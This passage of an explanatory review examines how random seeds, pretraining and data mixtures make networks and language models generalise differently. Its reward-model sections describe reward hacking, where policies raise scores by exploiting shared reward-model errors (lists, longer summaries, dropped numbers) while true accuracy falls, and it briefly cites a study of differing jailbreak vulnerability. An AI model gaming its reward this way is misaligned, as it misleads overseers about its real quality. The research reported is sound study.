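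That leaves 44% unexplained, and some results do not fit. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have also learned something about shape. Another 100 agents trained on a red line, which appears in only one grid on a black background. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no misgeneralization, and they say they cannot explain why the agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem.

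They also looked for rare behavior by training 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. With so many mazes, luck cannot explain a strong preference. But the researchers searched many measurements for oddities, so they were likely to find an unusual agent, and one case is weak evidence of how common such agents are. A simple 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. If the rate is 1 in 512, a developer who trains ten agents has about a 2% chance of seeing one.

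Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that their findings may apply only to toy problems. Real images rarely contain such pure colors, and the mazes may be too simple for agents to learn any meaningful generalization. They could not repeat the experiment on the most advanced models because it would be far too expensive. Still, their results show that an explanation of one trained agent's behavior may fail for another that differs only in its seed.

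### Preferences left over from earlier training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that maze agents' choices between unfamiliar objects were mostly coherent. They tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects and gave each object a score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for checking, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape generally influenced these agents more than color, the reverse of the original yellow-line result.

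Some agents learned to reach one object and then trained on another. After the second stage, they still valued the first object's features to some extent, even when the new goal did not share them. Brown and Young model this with ten numbers that represent how much an agent values each feature. Training on a goal changes these numbers only in a direction set by the goal's features, and only until the goal has enough value. The part of the agent's values outside that direction stays the same, as in the two-weight model, but here it comes from earlier training instead of a random start. Brown and Young used one seed per agent, so their experiment does not measure how much the seed matters.

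Language models also train in stages, and the later stages often use human judgments. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that is trained to predict whether code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the agent could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what a human engineer would say about it. The two goals lead to different predictions only for code that would fool the engineer.

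### How reward models work

Nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply. Developers therefore ask people to compare pairs of responses and train a reward model, a network that scores responses as a stand-in for human preference. If r(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, the usual training method assumes that

P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

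Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability of the choices people made.

Developers can use the scores in two ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores serve as rewards for training the language model, which is then called the policy. Both methods favor responses unlike those that people compared, so they tend to push the reward model out of distribution.

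*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, including D'Amour and Heller, 2023) tested whether reward models are underspecified. The team pretrained T5, a Google language model, with five different seeds, then fine-tuned each result with five more, producing 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion weights. The pretraining seed also determined which sample of text a model trained on.

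The 25 largest models predicted people's choices between summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. For replies by an AI assistant, the average was 69.2% and the standard deviation was 0.6 points. The table shows how often two of these models picked the same response as the best.

| Task | Candidates | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | Chance |
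|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| Summaries | 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| Assistant replies | 2 | 86% | 81% | 50% |
| Assistant replies | 16 | 55% | 44% | 6% |

Some of this disagreement may be trivial, because several of the 16 candidates may be almost equally good, and a tiny difference in scores can change the winner. The scores themselves are more informative. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored the winner well above an average summary. Models with the same pretraining seed gave the winner about 89% of that advantage, but models with different pretraining seeds gave it only 76%. Some shrinkage is inevitable, because picking the highest score favors summaries that the first model overrates. The gap between 89% and 76% suggests that models from the same pretraining run share some of those errors.

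### What the policy inherits

A policy trained against one reward model learns to produce whatever that model scores highly, including responses that it overrates. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its score by exploiting such errors instead of by improving its responses. To limit this, developers usually maximize

average reward − λ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance measures how much the policy's outputs have changed, and a smaller λ allows more change. As Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to write summaries, the reward models agreed less about how to rank the outputs. Agreement fell most when λ was small, and it was lower between models with different pretraining seeds than between models that shared one.

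They also tried ensembles of five reward models, combining the scores by averaging or a similar rule. In some ensembles, the models shared a pretraining seed and differed only in fine-tuning, while in others each model had its own pretraining seed. The next table gives results for assistant replies, using the smallest reward models and averaged scores. A larger reward model, trained on the same human comparisons, scored the finished policies.

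| λ | One reward model | Ensemble, same pretraining seed | Ensemble, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

When the policy was tightly constrained, the three methods performed almost equally well. As the constraint loosened, the judge's score first rose and then fell, and with a single reward model it collapsed. Varying the pretraining seed prevented most of the collapse, but not all.

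The largest reward models did better on this test. With a single model of this size, the judge's score fell only from 2.32 to 2.25 when λ dropped from 0.025 to 0.01. But the judge may share errors with the models it checks, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on these comparisons. With it, they found more reward hacking.

### Why ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking

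An ensemble can correct an error that only some of its members make, but Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors that all the members rewarded. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant replies in the human comparisons. After training, the policy trained with the ensemble wrote lists in roughly half of its replies, as did three of the policies trained with its individual members. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors.

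Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves into regions far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that when all the judges in any group share an error, their scores alone cannot reveal it.

More varied evaluators have not solved the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from different developers judged a policy's solutions to school mathematics problems, and their average judgment served as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. The researchers could detect the decline because mathematics problems have an answer key.

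### Newer reward models

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same set of about 50,000 comparisons, starting from Google's 2-billion-weight Gemma model. The ten gave noticeably different scores to the same response. They also differed in how far they scored preferred responses above rejected ones, so the disagreement was more than a constant offset. However, the ten models shared one frozen network and differed only in a final layer of 2,048 weights each, which trained for half a pass through the data. Some of the variation may therefore be left over from the random starting weights, and the experiment doesn't measure how much ten full training runs would differ.

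The disagreement was still useful for reducing the risk of making a model worse. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 small policies on the average score of the ten reward models, and 80 more with an added penalty that discouraged large changes where the ten disagreed. According to a larger reward model, 29% of the policies trained without the penalty did worse than the starting model, compared with 5% of those trained with the penalty. The two groups' average performance was statistically indistinguishable.

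The importance of pretraining has held up better. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The models scored one-word answers to 54 prompts, such as a request to name the greatest thing ever. Gemma-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom.

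The ten models had different training histories, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on identical data with identical settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Gemma and Llama versions narrowed early in training but never closed. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 or more comparisons from another data set. Models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. The results show that a reward model's values can depend partly on the network it started from, even when the human comparisons are identical. They do not measure the effect of chance, because these families differ in far more than a seed.

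Two studies have varied the seed when fine-tuning language models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* used three seeds and found moderate variation in scores for human-like cognitive biases, and somewhat less in scores on a general knowledge test. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) also used three seeds, across three language models and five sequences of training methods, and found that agreement with Democratic positions varied with the seed.

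Direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, generally reduced that variation. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it generates, so different seeds can lead to different answers and rewards even when the data are the same. Three seeds are enough to detect this variation, but far too few to find a preference as rare as the one that appeared in only one of 512 maze agents.

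## Why does one run learn one rule and the next run another?

A simple forecasting model shows how much can depend on a choice that the data leave open. D'Amour and colleagues use the SIR model of an epidemic, which divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R). The disease spreads at a transmission rate β, and an infected person stays infectious for D days on average, so the number of infected people changes at the rate

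dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D

The first term is new infections per day and the second is recoveries. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately.

Suppose the counts grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, so infections double about every three and a half days. At least two very different diseases could produce this growth rate.

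| | β = 0.3, D = 10 | β = 0.7, D = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Infected on day 30, starting from one per million | About 400 per million | About 400 per million |
| People each early case infects (βD) | 3 | 1.4 |
| Still susceptible at the peak | 33% | 71% |
| Infected at the peak | 30% | 4.5% |

Infections peak when new cases equal recoveries, which happens when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/(βD). In the model, the infected share is then 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD). A hospital planner would need to know which of the two epidemics was coming, but a month of perfect data would barely help to tell them apart.

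D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the SIR model, so any forecasting error had to come from the fitting. They fitted β and D to early infections by gradient descent, varying only the starting value of D. The fitted models matched the early data equally well but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The forecasts also depended on the distribution of starting values, so if most runs predict a small epidemic, that may reflect the starting values more than the data. Epidemiologists deal with the problem by using other evidence, such as measurements of the virus in patients to estimate D and surveys of social contact to estimate β.

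### Random features

In the epidemic model, as in the earlier example with two equal features, giving every run the same starting point would make the results identical. D'Amour and colleagues also analyze a small neural network in which the trained weights always start at zero and runs still differ. It computes

f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx)

where σ is a simple nonlinear function. The first-layer weights, W, are random and never change. Each row of W defines a feature of the input, and training sets only θ, the weights that combine the features. If there are more features than training examples, gradient descent from zero finds the smallest θ that fits the examples perfectly. The random features are then the only source of variation.

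D'Amour and colleagues calculated what happens as the numbers of examples, features and input dimensions all grow in fixed proportion. Two networks with independently drawn features have almost the same in-distribution error, but their outputs differ nearly as much as that level of error allows. The researchers then designed a small vector to harm one particular network when added to every input. This shift roughly tripled that network's error and hardly affected a network with different features.

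Each network therefore has its own weaknesses. But the researchers used their knowledge of the target's features to choose the shift, so we cannot infer from their result how often an ordinary change, such as a new camera, would expose such a weakness.

### Basins

Both examples are simple enough to solve with equations. For larger networks, researchers often think of training as movement through a loss landscape. Each setting of the weights is a location, the loss is its height, and gradient descent moves downhill. A basin is a low region surrounded by higher ground.

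To find out whether two trained networks are in the same basin, researchers can mix their weights, θ_A and θ_B, in varying proportions:

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, for α between 0 and 1

Researchers can compare two trained networks by measuring the loss along a straight line between their weights. The networks are linearly connected if the loss stays low along the whole line, and a rise in the middle is called a barrier. The two-feature example has no barriers, since the average of any two perfect solutions is also perfect. Neural networks can have barriers because the average of two good solutions can be bad.

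In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues applied this method to the 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues had found to differ on sentences with rearranged words. They compared the five copies that did best on the sentences designed to expose the word-overlap shortcut with the five that did worst. Copies within each group were linearly connected to one another, but there was usually a barrier between a good copy and a bad one, even though they measured the loss on ordinary sentences, where all the copies had similar accuracy.

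When Juneja and colleagues grouped all the copies by the barriers between them, they found two clusters. Copies in the smaller cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words. Those in the larger cluster were sensitive to grammatical structure, but they often used another shortcut, accepting a hypothesis if it was a grammatical unit of the premise. A copy's position relative to the two clusters predicted its accuracy on the overlap sentences much better than did the steepness of the landscape around it, which some researchers associate with poor generalization. Copies near the edge of one cluster behaved a little more like those in the other.

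The researchers found similar clusters among networks trained to recognize duplicate questions. These clusters differed in how well their networks handled changes in word order. As fine-tuning continued, some networks near the boundary moved toward the better cluster, but those near the center of either cluster moved further in. More training would therefore not have corrected the networks near the center of the worse cluster.

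Other work suggests that runs separate early. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that a tiny change to the weights near the start of training reliably leads otherwise identical runs to different low points of the loss. The same change has much less effect later.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for where the two groups of BERT copies differ internally. They joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another and measured accuracy on ordinary sentences. Copies from the same group could be joined almost anywhere with little loss. When the copies came from different groups, accuracy dropped sharply only if the join came after about three-quarters of the layers. The copies therefore seem to process sentences similarly until the last few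 layers, which is plausible because they began fine-tuning with the same pretrained weights.

### Other causes of barriers

Two networks can follow the same rule and still have a barrier between them. Swapping a network's neurons around doesn't change what it computes, but averaging the weights of the original and the swapped copy can give a bad network. Juneja and colleagues checked for this by trying to match neurons across the networks they compared, and found that the neurons were already aligned.

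Networks trained from scratch are harder to compare. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), linear connections typically require the networks to share the early part of their training or someone to rearrange the neurons to match. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports that even matching may not be enough. The study retrained a Transformer after giving all its layers new random weights, and found linear connections only on small data sets. On larger ones, including ImageNet and a collection of Wikipedia text, the barriers remained after an extensive search for the best match between components. The networks may have learned different rules, or the search may have missed the right match.

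In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) make the stronger claim that a barrier implies different mechanisms once such rearrangements are accounted for. They define a mechanism as the set of input attributes that affect a network's predictions, such as an object's shape or its background. They trained some networks on photographs with an added small box, whose position depended on the class, and others on photographs without the box. A barrier separated networks that relied on the box from those that used the photograph itself, although a curved path of low loss still connected them. Because the two groups trained on different data, this is better evidence that different mechanisms cause barriers than that every barrier comes from different mechanisms.

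Even runs that share a basin may behave differently. Juneja and colleagues note that earlier studies of image classifiers overwhelmingly suggested that all runs lie in one basin once their neurons are matched. If that is true of the ResNet-50 networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained, those networks differed greatly on pixelated photographs despite sharing a basin.

### Word order or tree structure

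The landscape depends on the training data, so changing the data can change how much the seed matters. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, tested this by teaching small Transformers to turn English statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network could learn to move the first auxiliary verb (here, "does"), which is a rule about word order. Or it could learn to move the main clause's auxiliary, which requires knowing the sentence's tree structure, or how its phrases and clauses nest.

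All the training questions fit both rules, but they give different results for a statement such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The tree rule gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the word-order rule moves "doesn't" and produces nonsense. On a test of such statements, a network that follows the tree rule scores 100% and one that follows the word-order rule scores 0%.

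The networks also had to copy statements unchanged. Copying does not favor either rule for forming questions, so these statements could include center-embedded sentences, in which one clause interrupts another. In "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table", the clause "that unlock the cabinet" separates "keys" from its verb, "are". In a right-branching sentence, any additional clause comes at the end, so the main subject and verb stay close together. A network can predict the next word in a right-branching sentence by looking at nearby words, but it can predict center-embedded sentences more easily if it tracks which clause each word belongs to.

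Qin and colleagues changed only the statements that networks were trained to copy, and trained networks with 50 seeds on each version. Every network scored 100% on familiar questions. On new questions, the networks strongly favored the tree rule when all the copied statements were center-embedded, but all 50 seeds failed to learn it when none were. In the second case, retraining with new seeds did not reveal that copying different statements would have led to the correct rule.

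They also trained networks on mixtures, each with 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements to copy.

| Statements to copy | Results on new questions |
|---|---|
| All center-embedded | Mostly the tree rule |
| 1% right-branching | The tree rule much less often |
| 10% right-branching | Stable runs split between 100% and 0% |
| 99% right-branching | The word-order rule, with scores of 0% |
| All right-branching | Neither rule, with scores around 25% |

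To measure stability, Qin and colleagues tested each network every 2,000 training steps and averaged the changes in its accuracy on new questions. Whatever the mixture, all the stable runs finished at 100% or 0% on these questions. A run could have settled at 60%, so this is good evidence that each stable network had learned one rule. In the other runs, accuracy on new questions swung widely and often finished somewhere in between, while accuracy on familiar questions stayed stable. The clusters at 100% and 0% are clear only when these unstable runs are left out.

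When training stops also matters. On the original data set for this task, which contains both kinds of statement, every run scored 0% on new questions at about the point where the training loss stopped falling. Some runs moved toward the tree rule only later. Someone who stopped all the runs at that point would have seen them agree completely on the wrong rule and missed the wide disagreement that emerged with more training.

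### Complexity and diversity

Qin and colleagues attribute these results to two properties of the data. Complexity is the share of center-embedded sentences, and it determines which rule a network tends to learn. Diversity is the number of different syntax trees, and it determines whether the network learns a general rule at all. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have the same tree, so adding the second to a data set that contains the first does not increase diversity.

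To separate the two properties, they used only center-embedded statements and varied the number of trees:

- With fewer than five trees, training was stable but the networks memorized. Networks that had copied statements with only one tree applied the tree rule to similar sentences and did no better than chance on very different ones.
- With about 5 to 20 trees, runs were unstable and their results varied with the seed.
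- With 50 or more trees, runs reliably learned the tree rule.

The same three stages appeared when 99% of the statements were right-branching, except that high diversity led networks to learn the word-order rule. Diversity therefore made networks more consistent but not more correct.

This helps to explain the odd last row of the table. Right-branching statements in this artificial language have little structural variety, so networks that copied only these learned neither rule. Making just 1% of the statements center-embedded added enough variety for networks to learn a rule, but the wrong one. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) describes a similar reversal in networks that learned two rules for continuing sequences. A little data for one rule could prevent a network from generalizing the other, while more data could help it generalize.

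Qin and colleagues found broadly similar results in a second grammar task. The networks had to put verbs into the present tense, and could match each verb either to its true subject or to the nearest noun. With 5% center-embedded sentences, most seeds did worse than chance on new right-branching sentences. When the share rose to 50%, most seeds learned to use the true subject. These experiments used a 72-word vocabulary and a simple artificial grammar, and Qin and colleagues caution that the findings may not extend to larger systems.

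### The type of network

Some types of network can learn the same rule from ambiguous data regardless of the seed. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) compared Transformers with LSTMs, using the bracket strings that fit both a counting rule and a nesting rule. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory as it goes. Unlike the Transformers, the LSTMs consistently learned the nesting rule.

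In the group's later paper, every LSTM got more than 60% of the new strings right when scored by the nesting rule. The Transformers' scores had one peak near 0%, where networks follow the counting rule, and a smaller one around 90%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to LSTMs' built-in preference for nested structure, which other studies have also found. The LSTMs were larger, with about 250,000 weights compared with at most 153,000 for the Transformers, so the comparison does not completely separate the effect of design from that of size.

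The single-layer Transformers never learned the nesting rule. All 60 that were trained with a penalty on large weights learned to count, whatever their seed. Of the 30 trained without the penalty, 18 classified new strings by the first bracket alone. Many single-layer networks seemed to use this first-bracket rule early in training, and Li and colleagues suspect that the penalty removes what is left of it. Without the penalty, the rule can remain undetected and determine how the network classifies unfamiliar strings.

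A seed usually controls both a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. The bracket experiment also varied each one separately, and the two had about the same effect. In the most extreme cases, changing just one of them moved a network's score on new strings by more than 90 percentage points.

### What pretraining leaves behind

The experiments on gender shortcuts and reward models showed that the pretraining seed still matters after fine-tuning, but they did not identify the cause. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small Transformers, differing only in their seeds, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The networks never received the cities' coordinates, so they had to learn an internal map from the statements.

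Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On new examples of this kind, the median network reached 89% accuracy. On examples that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the networks' pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another. Only 15 of the 278 networks reached 30%. Picking the networks with the lowest pretraining loss would have found no more of these 15 than picking at random.

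The pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed. When the researchers fine-tuned seven of the networks 14 times each, only those with middling scores varied much from run to run. They also paired the starting weights of some runs with the data order of others. Neither the weights nor the order of a successful run reliably produced another success, so a good result depended on the combination.

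To find the cause, Yang and Park altered the networks' internal representations of the cities. They took two networks that generalized badly and trained their representations to resemble those of a good network. After fine-tuning, accuracy on mixed examples rose to 28% in one and 27% in the other. When they trained the bad networks to imitate the good network's outputs, accuracy stayed at about 7%. In a separate version of the experiment, giving networks the true coordinates raised accuracy from 17% to 90%, while giving them shuffled coordinates had no effect. The representation therefore caused much of the difference between runs, but Yang and Park could not identify which of its properties mattered.

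Here too, some data made every run fail. When no pretraining statement related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere, none of 30 fine-tuning runs generalized to mixed examples. The networks had formed two separate maps, and the data barely constrained how to place one relative to the other.

Yang and Park repeated part of the experiment with Pythia-160M, a small language model whose developers released ten versions with different pretraining seeds. They taught the versions invented facts about which city a person lives in and which country a city is in, then asked which country each person lives in. The weakest version answered 22% of the new questions correctly. Training its later layers to resemble those of a strong version raised this to 40%. When the researchers only kept its representation close to its original state, it answered 26% correctly.

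## Does the divergence persist in larger and newer language models?

The ten versions of Pythia-160M come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the pretraining of small language models to measure the effect of the seed. It added nine new runs to the existing one for each of five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All 50 runs used the same 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text. The seed set the starting weights and how the software shuffled documents and packed them into training sequences.

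At each size, the runs generally had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Only two of the 50 were clear outliers. Both had 410 million weights, and their training loss spiked, so a developer would have noticed that something was wrong. The models' internal representations of grammar and meaning were also similar across seeds.

### Four phases of pretraining

Two models with the same accuracy can still assign different probabilities to the next word. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured this in five of the ten runs at each size. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions, p and q, over the possible next tokens s:

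KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s))

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical. If one model gives two candidate words probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.37 using natural logarithms. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over pairs of runs and 4,662 tokens of held-out text, and found four phases.

| Training steps | What the models learn | Similarity between runs |
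|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost nothing: every token gets a similar probability | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | How common each token is, whatever the context | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | To use the context | Falls sharply |
| After 2,000 | To make better use of earlier text | Slowly rises in larger models |

The models' loss fell steadily throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 they got better at predicting text while becoming less alike. Afterward, the larger models converged faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. One of the five 410-million-weight runs was an outlier in the PolyPythias tests, so typical models of that size may converge more than these results suggest.

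This is the most direct evidence that scale reduces divergence. We should expect this effect because a perfect model of the training text would give the same probabilities whatever its seed, so runs must become more alike as they approach that limit. However, this argument applies only to text from the same source as the training text.

### Skills that larger models learn reliably

Size also affects how many runs learn a skill at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. Networks with one layer had perfect accuracy on familiar lengths but never learned to handle longer numbers. With three layers, some runs succeeded and others failed, and the share that succeeded grew as the networks became larger. The seed therefore mattered most at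 intermediate sizes, where success was possible but not yet reliable.

For larger models, Zhao and colleagues approximated repeated pretraining with Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. They replaced a model's last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, then continued training, using 80 seeds for each mixture of training data. When 10% of the data came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the training runs of the 0.5-billion-weight version split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored at least about 25%, the score expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-weight version consistently scored around 25% or more. The smaller version also became reliable when exam questions made up more than 20% of the data.

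This supports the view that more weights and more relevant data reduce the role of chance. But the models differed mainly in whether they learned the answer format, which is much simpler than choosing between two general rules. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that skills also emerge at random during the training of Pythia models with up to 410 million weights. Scaling up can make a particular skill reliable while also making harder skills learnable, but only with some seeds.

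Some larger models have been very consistent across seeds. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports three runs, each with a different seed, of a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights, fine-tuned on worked solutions to mathematics problems. On a mathematics test, mean accuracy was 93.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. On graduate-level science questions, which were not part of the fine-tuning, mean accuracy was 51.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Early in fine-tuning, accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell from 94% to about 50%, then recovered to 89%. This drop and recovery occurred with all three seeds.

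### Familiar accuracy as a guide to unfamiliar accuracy

Models that do better on familiar data often do better on unfamiliar data too. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies that found this correlation in image recognition and language processing. In one of these studies, Miller and colleagues found that the relationship was almost a straight line after a probit transformation. This transformation replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard normal distribution that has that share of the distribution below it, so 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2.

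Mania and Sra explained the line by two conditions. The first is that the shift is mild, so a given input is about as likely to appear in the unfamiliar data as in the familiar data. The second is that a more accurate model rarely fails on inputs that a less accurate one gets right. Under these conditions, the better model gets right nearly everything the weaker one does, along with new inputs, many of which also raise its accuracy on the unfamiliar data. So if larger models are more accurate on familiar inputs, we should expect them to be more accurate on mildly unfamiliar ones too.

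The correlation doesn't help us choose between models that are equally accurate on familiar data. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT were within 1.2 percentage points of one another on familiar sentences, so no trend based on that score could have predicted which would do well on swapped sentences. Teney and colleagues describe five patterns that can appear when researchers plot models' accuracy on unfamiliar data against their accuracy on familiar data.

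| Pattern | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Rising line | The shift is mild |
| Vertical line | Underspecification: equal familiar accuracy, different unfamiliar accuracy |
| Horizontal line, low on the graph | The shift is too severe for any model to cope |
| No clear trend | Underspecification on a harder task |
| Falling line | Features that help on familiar data mislead on unfamiliar data |

An earlier large study had found the first four patterns but never a falling line. Teney and colleagues looked for one in microscope images of tissue, where the test images came from a hospital absent from the training data. They took ten networks pretrained with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten more seeds and between one and ten passes through the data. The pretraining seed affected accuracy on the new hospital's images even when accuracy on familiar images was similar.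 The retraining seed had little effect, but in nearly every pretrained network, more passes through the data slightly improved accuracy on familiar images and reduced it on the new hospital's images.

When the researchers pooled the networks and kept only those trained for ten passes, this trade-off disappeared from the graph, leaving a vertical line. They therefore suspect that earlier studies missed such trade-offs by sampling too few kinds of model. They also found inverse correlations in four of five other data sets, including one in which the test photographs swapped the usual backgrounds of two types of bird.

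In these cases, choosing the model that scores best on familiar inputs can mean choosing one that does worse on unfamiliar inputs. The cause is essentially the mismatch that D'Amour and colleagues distinguish from underspecification. The results show that this trade-off occurs in real data, but not how often it occurs in current language models, because most of the models were image classifiers and the only language model was a tiny BERT.

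Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested much larger models in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*. They fine-tuned Meta's OPT and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Each run used only 128 examples from the SNLI dataset. The table gives the mean accuracy of three runs and the spread between them, in percentages. Guessing would score 50%.

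| Test | OPT, 30 billion weights | OLMo2, 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 96.1 ± 0.1 | 98.0 ± 0.1 |
| MNLI | 86.0 ± 3.9 | 84.1 ± 5.1 |
| HANS | 58.8 ± 5.6 | 66.7 ± 2.7 |
| SciTail | 76.8 ± 2.3 | 60.7 ± 5.8 |
| PAWS | 49.7 ± 4.1 | 69.6 ± 0.9 |

Both models were almost perfectly consistent on familiar sentences and much less so on most of the others. Although they are far larger than BERT, they still did not do well on HANS, the set of sentence pairs that exposed BERT's reliance on word overlap. Fine-tuning on more than 128 examples would probably reduce the variation. When the researchers trained on MNLI instead, OLMo2's accuracy on familiar sentences varied by 12 points, so in that case the fine-tuning was unstable and an ordinary test would have revealed the problem.

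Boglioni and colleagues also checked whether success on one unfamiliar test predicts success on another. After they controlled for accuracy on familiar inputs, scores on the same two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. These correlations were no stronger in larger models.

### Rare words and individual answers

The stability of the PolyPythias also looks weaker when we consider individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared runs using Cohen's κ, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

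κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The agreement between runs, κ, rose to about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. On a test with four options, where chance agreement is about 25%, a κ of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. The models had nearly the same overall accuracy but often got different questions right. They were weak models, so some of the disagreement may come from questions on which they were close to guessing.

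Fehlauer and colleagues found that convergence was uneven across the vocabulary. Runs agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they were further apart at the end of training than at the start, though they started close only because untrained models give every token a similar probability. Common words dominate any average over ordinary text, so an average can hide disagreement about the words that carry most of a sentence's content.

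Larger models can vary more between runs. When Yang and Park repeated their test of invented facts on Pythia models with 410 million weights, accuracy ranged from 30% to 54%, compared with 21% to 32% at 160 million. The larger models were more accurate overall, but the gap between their best and worst runs was about twice as wide. The two outlier runs may explain some of this. As with BiT among the image classifiers, higher accuracy did not always bring more consistency.

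Models with a billion or more weights also differ between pretraining runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results for models with 1.3 billion weights, trained with eight different seeds on 100 billion tokens each. Their accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly, even when only the starting weights differed, although they were about equally good at predicting text. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared which harmful requests were refused by models with 1 billion weights. The correlation was 0.984 between models that differed only in their post-training seed, 0.811 between models with different pretraining seeds, and 0.779 between models pretrained on different data.

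### Seeds, data and sampled answers

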